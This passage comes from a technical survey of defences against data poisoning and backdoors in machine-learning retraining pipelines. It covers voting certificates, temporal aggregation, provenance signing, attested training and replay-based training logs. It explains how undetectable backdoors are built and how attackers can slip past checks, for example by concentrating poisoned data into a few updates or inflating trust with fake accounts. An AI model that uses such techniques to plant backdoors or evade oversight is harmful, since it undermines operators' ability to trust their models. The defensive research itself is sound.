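A hostile source can keep its discrepancy low by poisoning few of its records. If errors run from 0 to 1, poisoning 2% of a source's records raises its discrepancy by at most 0.02. At that rate, a source with 12,500 records could include 250 poisoned ones, enough for the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The theorem still holds, because it limits the average error on the real task, where the trigger does not appear. The rule protects much less against a good source with a few bad records than against a source that is bad overall.

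The reference set also has to be free of hostile data. Suppose the operator refreshes it from the incoming feed to keep up with drift, and C supplies most of that feed. C's discrepancy would then fall, A's would rise, and the rule would shift weight from the honest source A to the hostile source C.

Konstantinov and Lampert tested the rule on animal photographs, using one clean group of 500 images as the reference set and 59 other groups as sources. They ran 510 comparisons, combining 85 classification tasks with six kinds of corruption, such as blurred images and shuffled labels. With 10 corrupted sources, the rule clearly beat training on the reference set alone in 505 comparisons and tied in the other five. It clearly beat simple pooling in only 115 and tied in 395, so pooling was usually good enough when few sources were bad. With all 59 corrupted, the rule did as well as training on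 the reference set alone in every comparison. The corruptions were not designed to keep the discrepancy low, as an attacker's might be, so the tests are better evidence of resistance to bad data than to clever attacks.

### ANML's guarantee

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, add what the operator knows about each contributor. Their basic formula is

weight = q × v × r × T

The factor q measures how closely a record's effect on the model resembles that of other records, v indicates whether someone has verified the data, r is the contributor's reputation, and T measures how recent the data are. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A contributor with v = 0.1 and r = 0.15 keeps 1.5% of the weight that q and T alone would give, compared with 64% for one who scores 0.8 on both.

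The "guaranteed robustness" in the paper's title is much weaker than the bounds above. It applies to a version of the method with two fallback rules. If v × r exceeds 0.35 for every record, the method weights all records equally. If v × r has a correlation of 0.3 or less with q, the method ignores v and r and uses q alone, which makes it equivalent to an older defence called Krum. The proof consists of pointing out that the algorithm has these rules. The guarantee is therefore that ANML matches a known baseline in two situations, with no limit on how much damage an attacker can do to that baseline.

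Krum may be a poor baseline. On a data set of 20,000 land-cover records with 30% bad labels, its error rate was 34.1%, compared with 29.3% for no defence. The first rule also has a gap, because the method switches its weighting off if attackers and honest contributors all have good credentials.

The experiments are more useful than the proposition. On a set of 178 wine records, again with 30% bad labels, the multiplied formula beat Krum only when the correlation between credentials and data quality was about 0.5 or higher. With meaningless credentials, its error rate was 85% higher than Krum's. When attackers faked their credentials, a version that always blended the signals had an error rate of 20.5%, while the version with fallback rules matched Krum's 9.3%. The fallback is therefore worth having. However, Zahn and colleagues simulated all the credentials, and how well real ones track data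 quality is still unknown.

### Certificates from voting sub-models

A certificate is a guarantee about a single prediction. It states how many training items an attacker could add or remove without changing the answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by splitting the training data among many small models:

1. A hash function assigns each training item to one of k groups. The assignment depends only on the item itself, so adding one item never moves another.
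2. The operator trains a separate sub-model on each group.
3. The sub-models vote on each new input, and the most common answer wins.

One added item enters one group, so it can change at most one sub-model. Suppose 51 sub-models vote 36 to 15. Each vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two, so ten poisoned items can narrow the vote to 26 to 25, and an eleventh can change the answer. In general, the certified number of poisoned items is half the gap between the top two answers, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering an existing item counts as one removal and one addition, so the guarantee for this vote covers only five altered items.

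The certificate also applies when the training data is already poisoned. If the vote is 36 to 15 and the data contains at most ten hostile items, the ensemble would have given the same answer without them, whichever items they are. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protection covers backdoors too, provided that the trigger would not fool the ensemble without poisoned training data. The operator need not know the trigger in advance, because the votes on each input determine its certificate when it arrives.

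In a retraining loop, the limit applies to all the poisoned items in the training set, including those from earlier rounds. If the pipeline keeps its data and one poisoned item gets in every day, a 36-to-15 vote reaches its limit after ten days. The operator could raise the limit by training more sub-models, but even a unanimous vote certifies at most half as many items as there are sub-models. Tolerating 250 poisoned items would take at least 500 sub-models, each trained on about 1/500 of the data.

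Levine and Feizi's results show what this costs. The fourth column gives the number of added or removed items that the ensemble could tolerate while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly:

| Data set | Training images | Sub-models | Items tolerated | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one sub-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
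| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

Digits are easy enough to learn from a few dozen examples. In the photograph dataset, nine items are only 0.018% of the training set, and the ensemble gets almost a third of clean images wrong. Adding sub-models made the results worse because each had too little data and the votes became closer.

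The 50 sub-models for photographs took about 75 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and the 3,000 for digits took about 13 and a half hours, although an operator could train them in parallel. The hash spreads each new batch over all the groups, so a large batch requires retraining the whole ensemble. If the sub-models were large, this would be hard to fit into a five-hour cycle like Composer's.

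The guarantee sacrifices much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, because the sub-models can then share image features learned from the entire data set without its labels, and each needs far fewer examples. On the same photographs, 1,000 such sub-models reached 89.0% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels. This guarantee would not cover attackers who submit new files, such as the altered malware in Dolejš and colleagues' experiment, because they control more than the labels.

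### Whether tighter certificates are possible

If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting and a refinement called Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the sub-models learn from as few examples as possible. A constant factor can still matter in practice, but large improvements would then have to come from models that need less data, as in the label-only result.

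The proof may weaken if an item's group depends on the other training data. In *Data Partitioning and Compensation Techniques for Secure Training of Machine Learning Models*, Mauri groups items using a risk score based on how close each item lies to an estimated boundary between classes. That boundary depends on the other training items, so a poisoned item could move honest ones into different groups and affect several sub-models. The rule that each item affects only one sub-model therefore does not automatically hold.

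Other researchers certify one ordinary model instead of an ensemble. They calculate the range of results that training could produce under any permitted poisoning. Earlier methods for neural networks overestimate this range, so they may fail to certify a safe prediction. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes the overestimate. Its certificates are sound (every certified prediction is safe) and complete (the method certifies every safe prediction). They apply to standard training procedures without modification.

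Computing exact certificates with mixed-integer programming probably scales poorly. The technique solves optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, and the time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of those variables. An exact certificate also does not make a model more robust; if eleven items can flip a prediction, it only confirms that they can.

### Limiting when the poison arrived

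Certificates that limit the number of poisoned items are of little use against an attacker who can easily send more, for instance by posing as many users. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead limits an attack's earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is the time between its first and last poisoned items. Within those limits, the attacker may add or remove any number of items. The key assumption is that nobody can give an item a date outside the attack period.

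Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains one new model in each period, using only data from the last n periods. The latest k models then vote on each prediction. Suppose a pipeline trains one model a month on that month's data, and the latest 24 vote 18 to 6. An attack that began in the last 11 months can affect only the newest 11 models. If the six dissenting models are all among these, the 13 older models all voted with the majority, and they outvote the newest 11 however many items the attacker poisons. If the six dissenters are the oldest models, the same vote is safe only against attacks that began in the last five months. The operator can calculate this limit for every prediction from the votes alone.

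A second theorem covers attacks that may have started at any time but lasted at most τ periods. If each model trains on the last n periods, such an attack can affect at most τ + n − 1 consecutive models. A one-month attack therefore affects one model if each trains on a single month, and 12 if each trains on the last 12 months.

Wang and Feizi tested the defence by sorting news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories, training a new model every month. With 24 models voting, the defence was provably robust for a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began at most 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted at most 6 to 9 months. Overall accuracy fell only slightly from a baseline of 54.1%. Training takes little extra compute because the pipeline builds one new model each month and reuses the rest, but each prediction needs votes from 24 models.

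The defence could lose more accuracy on subjects where the data drifts faster. For world news, a model trained on only the latest month was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 25.6% for one trained on the latest 12 months. On fast-changing subjects like this, votes from two-year-old models may do more harm than good.

Temporal aggregation also recovers after an attack ends. The affected models are dropped from the vote one by one, and none remain after 24 months. Partition voting on a permanent data set never recovers this way. But neither guarantee holds against an attacker who persists. After a little more than a year of monthly poisoning, the attacker may control more than half of the 24 models.

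The dates need to come from a clock the attacker cannot influence. The safest choice is the time the pipeline first received an item. A publication date on someone else's website is weaker evidence, because an intruder might edit an old page without changing its date. If the pipeline stores a cryptographic hash with each date, it can treat the edited page as new. Receipt dates do not help an operator who downloads an old archive today, because every item would get today's date and the guarantee would have no history to rely on.

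### Conditions that a live pipeline can break

Both voting methods require the sub-models to be independent. If each training round starts from the previous weights, one month of hostile data could affect all later votes. Shared components cause the same problem. In the news experiment, all the voting models used features from the same pre-trained language model, RoBERTa, and the theorems don't cover a backdoor in RoBERTa.

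Training on the same data must also always produce the same model, because the proofs compare the actual sub-models with those that clean data would have produced. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the items and fixing all random choices in advance. Voting works much better for models that choose from a fixed list of answers than for language models that write free text, because two good free-text answers rarely match word for word.

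The hardest condition to meet is that the attack leaves the honest data unchanged. Bose and colleagues describe earlier certificates as covering only attackers who poison a data set once, before training. The vote-counting argument does hold however the attacker chooses the poisoned items, even after watching the model, but only if honest users would have sent the same data without the attack. In a loop like Composer's, a few poisoned items that change the model can also change thousands of honest records in the next round, and a certificate for ten poisoned items does not cover those changes.

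## Proving where a set of weights came from

The guarantees in the last section assume that the operator ran the training as described. A contractor who trains the model, or an intruder on the training machines, can depart from that procedure. Scanners that examine finished weights catch some backdoors, but cryptographers have proved that others would escape every practical scanner. Operators therefore have reason to check where a model came from as well as what it contains.

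### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor that lets anyone with the secret key get a loan approved by changing the last few digits of the requested amount. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" excludes methods such as trying every possible key, which become impractical as the key gets longer.

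What an inspection can prove depends on what the inspector can see. A black-box inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs. An attacker can hide a backdoor from such an inspector in any classifier, as long as one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. Without the signing key, an inspector has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, however many inputs they try.

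An inspector who can read the model's code might still notice the checker. Its running time could also reveal it, because the signatures require heavy computation. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), which built this backdoor for image classifiers, names that computation as the method's main drawback.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove much less about a white-box inspector, who sees all the weights and the training data. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. For one such design, Random Fourier Features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as does much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The numbers look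 ordinary but contain a hidden pattern, and adding the attacker's key to any input flips the model's answer.

Two papers from 2026 extend the white-box result to deeper networks. The backdoor in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) still needs a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that roughly preserve distances. It lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Honest models also contain such pairs of inputs, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell a backdoored model from an honest one. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that people without the key to the Random Fourier Features backdoor can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively.

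Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, attack ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. They add a faint pattern to a few columns of weights and cover it with random noise. Assuming that a statistical problem called Sparse PCA is hard, no efficient inspector can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the same classifier with only noise added. On a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor's trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors scored an average of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0.

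| Result | What the inspector sees | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | All weights and training data | One hidden layer, random first-layer weights | Lattice problems or Sparse PCA are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for hiding the backdoor; standard cryptography for keeping others from using it |
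| Choudhary and colleagues | All weights | Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard |

None of these white-box results covers language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier construction that does. It relies on a form of program scrambling that is far from practical, and even its honest models must contain scrambled circuits.

A retraining pipeline also has defences that these theorems leave out. Choudhary and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, which might be enough for a release gate to reject the model. An operator who stored a hash when training finished would also see that someone had changed the weights. The operator could not tell a backdoor from harmless noise, but any unexplained change is enough reason to reject the file.

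The white-box attackers all control the random numbers or the weights. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get the same protection. A model that acquires a backdoor from labelled examples has to learn which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, could run the same training and recognise the trigger just as well. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted this kind of reconstruction.

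Kaneko's theorem does not give the defender a way to get those examples, and it does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret trigger rule. Still, it suggests that proof of origin is useful. If an operator can show that a model came from the declared data, the declared program and honestly generated random numbers, the attacker has to insert any backdoor through the data, where it is harder to hide.

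### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing backdoors without detecting them to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5 modulo 100, the procedure picks a random number, say 20, and uses the program to compute 7 + 20, which is 27, and 5 − 20, which is 85 modulo 100. It then uses the program to add 27 and 85, which gives 12. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum. Corrupting the answer to 7 + 5 doesn't help an attacker, because the procedure almost never runs the program on those two numbers.

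This works because addition has a known structure, which lets the defender replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results when the correct labels nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or a function such as a shallow decision tree. They also show that no method can work without some assumption about the data. Nobody has shown that malware labels or good answers to programming questions have such structure, so most retraining pipelines cannot yet use this defence.

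Another option is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. The earlier paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proves that this neutralises backdoors whose triggers change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The same paper shows how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not change. A pipeline that started each round from such a model would keep the backdoor indefinitely. This extreme version should be easy to spot, because retraining would not change the weights.

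### Signed records for data, code and models

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane) extends signed hashes from single files to the whole training process with a system called VAMP. Each data set, piece of software and model gets a manifest, a small signed file with the object's identity and hashes. A model's manifest also points to the manifests of the data and any earlier model it was built from. Before training, the pipeline checks the signatures, recomputes the hashes and stops if they do not match those in the manifest. For large data sets, it can check each small batch as it loads.

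VAMP also records the manifests in a public ledger that preserves their order. A signature alone cannot reliably establish that order, because the signer may control the clock that dates it. A ledger entry would give an operator the trustworthy date that temporal aggregation needs.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies a similar scheme, developed for photographs and video, to models. It recommends that every saved version of a model list the previous version and the training data as "ingredients". In a retraining loop, version 12 would list version 11 and the twelfth batch of data. If the operator later learns that batch 7 was poisoned, the records show that versions 7 to 12 are affected and that version 6 is the latest safe one. The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing specification has a narrower purpose and uses a signed list of hashes of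 a model's files.

Stokes and colleagues write that if the hashes of the data, software and model all check out, the system's integrity is assured. But the hashes can only reveal changes made after signing. If a data set already contains a hostile record when its creator computes the hash, the data will still pass the check. Their paper describes a design and reports no attack experiments.

Signing the source files also doesn't verify the converted files if another program converts them before use. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that a compromised build system can restore a backdoor that someone has removed from a model. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which separate machines convert the same source and compare the results.

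### Attested training on remote devices

Attestation goes further than a signature because it gives evidence of how the software ran. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system for devices that take part in federated learning.

1. The server sends each device the current model and a fresh random number.
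2. The device trains the model. A recorder in a protected area of its processor logs which parts of the program run and what changes the important variables, such as the weights and the learning rate.
3. The protected area signs the log together with the update and the random number, so that the device cannot reuse an old report.
4. The server compares the log with the expected course of training and discards the update if they differ.

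Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 devices and tried to plant a backdoor in two ways, by redirecting the program to a malicious training routine and by replacing honest updates with malicious ones. With Sentinel, the backdoor failed in all eight settings tested. With FLTrust, a defence that evaluates the updates themselves, it worked between 0.1% and 49.5% of the time. On Raspberry Pi computers, Sentinel added 8.7% to 20% to the running time and less than 1% to memory use, and the server checked each report in a few milliseconds.

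Both attacks interfere with exactly what the recorder monitors, which makes the perfect score less surprising. Sentinel makes the data set read-only once training starts, but a data set poisoned before loading would produce a normal log. The system also does not defend against attackers with physical access to the device. Anyone can put a misleading object in front of a camera, so a drone could train correctly on hostile images and send a valid report.

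### Proof-of-learning and how attackers forged it

A verifier without special hardware can repeat part of the training instead. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the trainer logs the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. The verifier starts from one logged set of weights, repeats the training up to the next set and compares the result with the logged weights. The two rarely match exactly because graphics processors introduce small random differences, so the verifier has to accept any result within a set tolerance.

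Attackers soon found ways to forge the log. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the attacker starts with a finished model and invents a short series of earlier weights leading up to it. For each neighbouring pair, the attacker takes an ordinary data point and adjusts it slightly until training on it appears to turn one set of weights into the next. The tolerance makes this easier, because if two neighbouring sets of weights differ by less than the tolerance, the attacker can use data that barely change the model.

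*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) doubts that another proposed forgery would work, in which the attacker trains honestly for a few steps and then jumps to the finished model in a single step. But Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that forgeries in two earlier papers had broken the schemes based on repeating the training, and that nobody had fixed the weakness. They also broke a second type of scheme, which checks only whether the logged weights have the statistical features of honest training.

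These schemes were mainly meant to settle who owns a model. Jia and colleagues count a forgery as dishonest only if it takes less computation than the proof itself, because a thief wants to avoid training the model. Someone planting a backdoor may be willing to use more computation, so even an unbroken proof-of-learning scheme might not protect a retraining pipeline.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

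A zero-knowledge proof can show that every training step followed the declared algorithm without revealing the data or the weights. Forging one is as hard as breaking the underlying cryptography, so this would be the strongest evidence of origin if it were practical. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 2 billion parameters would need about three minutes per update, and training can take many thousands of updates. The paper also mentions a 2026 proposal to use dedicated hardware to prove the training of the largest models, but describes it as a formal sketch.

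### How Training Witnesses works

Liu and Sharma's own method combines a log of every update with occasional replays. It works as follows:

1. The trainer declares a starting model and an update program, and the log opens with hashes of both.
2. Before each update, the system records a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and of the optimiser state (the running averages and settings that training carries from step to step).
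3. After the update, it records new fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state.
4. A random draw, computed from a hash of the records so far, decides whether to replay the update. The trainer cannot predict the draw before committing to the result.
5. If the draw selects the update, the system runs the declared program again on the same inputs. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight.
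6. The system signs the record and includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can later remove or reorder records without breaking the chain.

Someone who receives the model can then check the chain, confirm that the fingerprints after each update match those before the next, and look up the delivered model's fingerprint in the log.

Suppose the system replays a share p of the updates and a replay always exposes a false one. A single false update escapes with probability 1 − p. Since the draws are independent, k false updates all escape with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

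1 − (1 − p)^k

| False updates | Chance of detection, 1% replayed | Chance of detection, 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95.1% | over 99.9% |
| 459 | 99.0% | over 99.9% |

Replays alone would not catch a trainer who ran every update honestly but altered the weights between updates, because each replay would start from the altered weights and give the expected result. The system catches this by using the fingerprints to check that the weights at the end of one update match those at the start of the next. It does this at every step instead of at 1% of them.

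The weight fingerprint, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, has to be quick to compute. The system multiplies each row of weights by a fixed random matrix, which reduces the row to fewer numbers, and then hashes the result. For example, a row of two weights, a and b, might have the sketch 0.6a + 0.8b. Changing only one weight always changes the sketch, but adding 0.8 to a and subtracting 0.6 from b does not, since 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. In general, if the sketch keeps l numbers per row, an attacker has to change at least l + 1 weights in that row, in exactly the right proportions, to go unnoticed.

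### What it costs and what it catches

Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two graphics processors, with 1% of updates replayed, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, a five-hour retraining cycle spent entirely on training would take at most just under six hours.

Liu and Sharma tested detection on a model with 100 million parameters. They secretly added, removed or replaced training text, and the system caught nearly every attack that was large enough to matter, judging by earlier poisoning studies. The results closely matched the formula. An earlier statistical method did badly when the trainer added undeclared text, because a model can show every sign of having learned the declared data and also have learned something else.

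In these tests, the tampering was spread evenly over the training run, which favours the defender because the formula depends on the number of false updates rather than the number of poisoned documents. If an attacker adds 250 undeclared documents, one per update, a verifier with a 1% replay rate catches the attack 92% of the time. If the same 250 documents are packed into five updates, the chance falls to 4.9%. A single false update could even replace the model with one trained elsewhere, and under the theorem the verifier would have at most a 1% chance of catching it.

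This matters more for retraining than for the long training runs that Liu and Sharma consider. If a retraining round has only 200 updates and the system replays each with a 1% probability, it replays none in about 13% of rounds. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false updates, the operator would have to replay about 26% of all updates. Replaying every update may be feasible for a small model, but it means doing the training twice.

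The worst-case guarantee is weaker still, because a replay does not always expose a false update. An attacker might find a change to the weights that leaves both the sketch and the optimiser state correct, so that only the check of one random weight could reveal it. If the attacker changed 1,000 of 100 million weights, that check would detect the change once in 100,000 replays. Liu and Sharma searched for harmful changes that the sketch would miss, and the sketch detected every attempt they report. This is good evidence against simple versions of the attack, but the formula is still not a guarantee.

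### Who keeps the log and where training starts

The log is only as trustworthy as the attestor, the program that writes it, which runs on the trainer's own computer. For their proofs, Liu and Sharma assume that the attestor comes with cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. Their fast version instead hides its keys and code in a scrambled program and relies on the trainer being unable to extract or imitate them. The reported overheads are for this less secure version. They asked an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, to forge a log, and it failed after eight hours of work, but a determined attacker would have much longer. There has been no full professional security audit.

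An operator who runs the training in-house could put the attestor on a separate machine that the training staff cannot access. This would rely less on the scrambling, but it would not help against someone who controls both machines.

The method also assumes that the starting weights hide nothing important, but in the Random Fourier Features attack they contain the whole backdoor. A trainer could generate backdoored starting weights, declare them openly and run every update honestly, and the log would still be valid. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent this: the verifier supplies the random numbers for the starting weights, the trainer proves that they were drawn properly, or several servers generate them together so that one honest server is enough.

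Each round of a retraining loop usually starts from the previous model's weights, so a perfect log of round 12 shows only that round 12 was run honestly. To trust the model, the operator must either have a log for every round back to a starting point they have reason to trust, or occasionally train from scratch with fresh random numbers.

### Accurate records of poisoned training

The mislabelled malware in Dolejš and colleagues' experiment enters through the normal feed, so even signed data, attested hardware, trusted random numbers and a replay of every update would not stop it. The record of training could be completely accurate even though the data had poisoned the model.

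The record does help once someone has found the poisoned text. Training Witnesses stores hashes of short stretches of the training text, so an operator can check whether a model was trained on a particular passage. The search finds only exact matches, so if an attacker reworded each poisoned document, the operator would have to find every version separately.

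## Experiments that score data by its source

Operators can also use provenance records before training to decide how much influence each item should get. Konstantinov and Lampert's rule weights each source by comparing its records with a reference set. Other methods use how the data were handled, how the source behaved in the past, or how many separate senders supplied similar data. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) lists weighting data sources and choosing participants for federated learning among the decisions that reputation scores already automate.

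### Turning handling records into a score

Project Alvarium is an open-source framework for scoring data from sensors and other devices. Each time a device or server handles a reading, the software attaches a note (an "annotation") about the security measures in place. FOSDEM's *Building a community-owned data confidence fabric with distributed ledgers and smart contracts* (2024), a conference talk by engineers from Dell and University College Cork, gives an example in which each measure earns one point. The measures include a security chip in the source device, a check that the device started with approved software, encryption on the server, a verified signature and an entry in a shared ledger. A reading with every measure in place scores six, and one that lacks only the security chip scores five.

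The user of the data calculates the score at the end and chooses the weights, so two organisations can score the same reading differently. The equal weights in the talk are placeholders. Dell Technologies' *Building the First Data Confidence Fabric* describes an earlier prototype that also added up points, with a "Perfect 10" as the goal. The newer demonstration software, Alvarium's *scoring-apps-go* (2024), lets an operator set the weights by policy.

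A serious flaw of simple addition is that a reading with a failed signature could score five out of six, the same as a reading from an old device without a security chip. The failed signature is evidence of tampering, whereas the missing chip only means there is less evidence of safety. The project's own page, LF Edge's *Alvarium*, suggests that some factors should reduce the score to zero, which would fix this case.

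The score measures only how the data were handled, so wrong readings from a badly placed sensor can still get six out of six.

The annotations also add overhead, since each reading needs several of them and may need a ledger transaction. In *Efficient Data Confidence Fabrics with compact annotations*, Khalid, Murphy and colleagues (2025) improved transaction efficiency by up to 93% with smaller annotations and fewer transactions.

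### Using the scores as training weights

Murphy, Roedig and colleagues (2023), in *Towards trust-based data weighting in machine learning*, tested whether scores on Alvarium's scale could improve a model. They altered part of a training set, scored the rows in that part 1 and all other rows 10, and used the scores as weights in training. They compared this with discarding the low-scoring rows and with weighting all rows equally, varying the low-scoring part from 10% to 90% of the training set.

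One task was to predict house prices in California from location and income. The researchers gave each row in the suspect portion a 50% chance of having its latitude moved two degrees north, which put expensive city homes in cheap areas. The other task was to predict the jobs of a Portuguese bank's customers, and the researchers replaced the job in each suspect row with a random one.

On the housing data, a model trained on unaltered rows explained 82.4% of the variation in prices. Discarding the suspect rows made the model only slightly worse when there were few of them, but its performance fell further as the training set shrank. Keeping suspect rows at low weight could give better results than discarding them. Treating all rows equally also worked poorly as the share of suspect rows grew.

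The way the researchers altered the housing data helps explain this result. When 90% of the rows were suspect, only about 45% of all rows had been altered, and those kept the correct income and price. Discarding the suspect rows therefore removed about as many sound rows as altered ones. If the learner treats a row with weight 10 as ten copies of a row with weight 1, the altered rows had about 24% of the total weight.

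Down-weighting was generally the best option on the bank data too, but this evidence is weaker. The model was right only 41.1% of the time even with clean data, and the results chart covers a range of only 2.5 percentage points and shows no margins of error. It is also less clear what a model could learn about jobs from rows with random jobs.

The main limitation is that Murphy and colleagues knew which portion they had altered and set the scores accordingly. The experiment shows what an operator could gain from accurate scores, but not whether security annotations can provide them. Inaccurate scores can help the attacker. Suppose 10% of the rows are poisoned and come from well-secured devices that score 10, while half of the honest rows come from old devices that score 1 and the other half also score 10. Weighting the rows by score then raises the poisoned rows' share of the total weight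 from 10% to about 17%. Zahn and colleagues' simulations suggest the same danger, since meaningless credentials raised ANML's error rate.

One possible remedy is to learn how much weight to give each annotation. The 2023 paper suggests changing the weight of one security feature and checking whether the model gets worse. *Systematic Security Context Weighting for Trust Algorithms via AI/ML Model Performance Analysis* (Murphy, Sreenan and Roedig, 2025) takes up the idea of setting weights from model performance. This approach could reveal a batch of faulty sensors but would probably miss a backdoor.

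### Opinions that include uncertainty

A single score cannot show whether a source is bad or merely unknown. Subjective logic, a calculus developed by Audun Jøsang, separates the two by splitting an opinion into belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to one. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, calculate an opinion from r pieces of good evidence and s pieces of bad evidence:

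(b, d, u) = (r, s, W) / (W + r + s)

The constant W, set to 2, determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. A source with 16 good batches and 2 bad ones gets (16, 2, 2)/20, or (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A new source gets (0, 0, 1).

The usual formula for reducing an opinion to a single number is b + a × u, where a is the probability assumed without evidence. If a is 0.5, a new source gets 0.5, and so does a source with 50 good batches and 50 bad ones, whose opinion is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). An operator could reasonably put the new source on trial and drop the other, but would need the full opinions to tell them apart.

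Operators often get opinions second-hand, for example when a partner organisation vouches for a data supplier. The standard rule, called discounting, multiplies the reported belief and disbelief by the operator's belief in the partner and assigns the rest to uncertainty. If the operator's belief in the partner is 0.5 and the partner reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, the operator's opinion of the supplier becomes (0.4, 0.05, 0.55).

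In *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013) object that this rule discards information about the messenger's mistakes. Suppose the operator's opinion of a messenger is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the messenger reports something as certain. The standard rule gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), but they argue that the result should be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With a = 0.5, these opinions convert to 0.75 and 0.6, so a pipeline with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the report under the standard rule and reject it under theirs.

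In the experiments, most of the alternative rules were about as accurate as the standard rule after opinions were converted to a single number. The alternatives estimated the full opinion better in all but one case, and one of them beat the standard rule on both measures. An operator who uses only the final number may therefore gain little by switching.

Combining opinions from several sources can let an attacker inflate trust by opening many accounts. The standard rule for independent sources is equivalent to adding up their evidence. An account with two good records and no bad ones has a belief of 0.5. If an attacker opens 20 such accounts and uses them all to vouch for the same data, the combined belief is 40/42, or 0.95. Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, list attacks with many fake identities, called Sybil attacks, among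 the main weaknesses of reputation systems, along with collusion and fake reviews. Averaging the opinions would keep the belief at 0.5 but would also give no credit when independent sources agree.

### When a trusted source turns hostile

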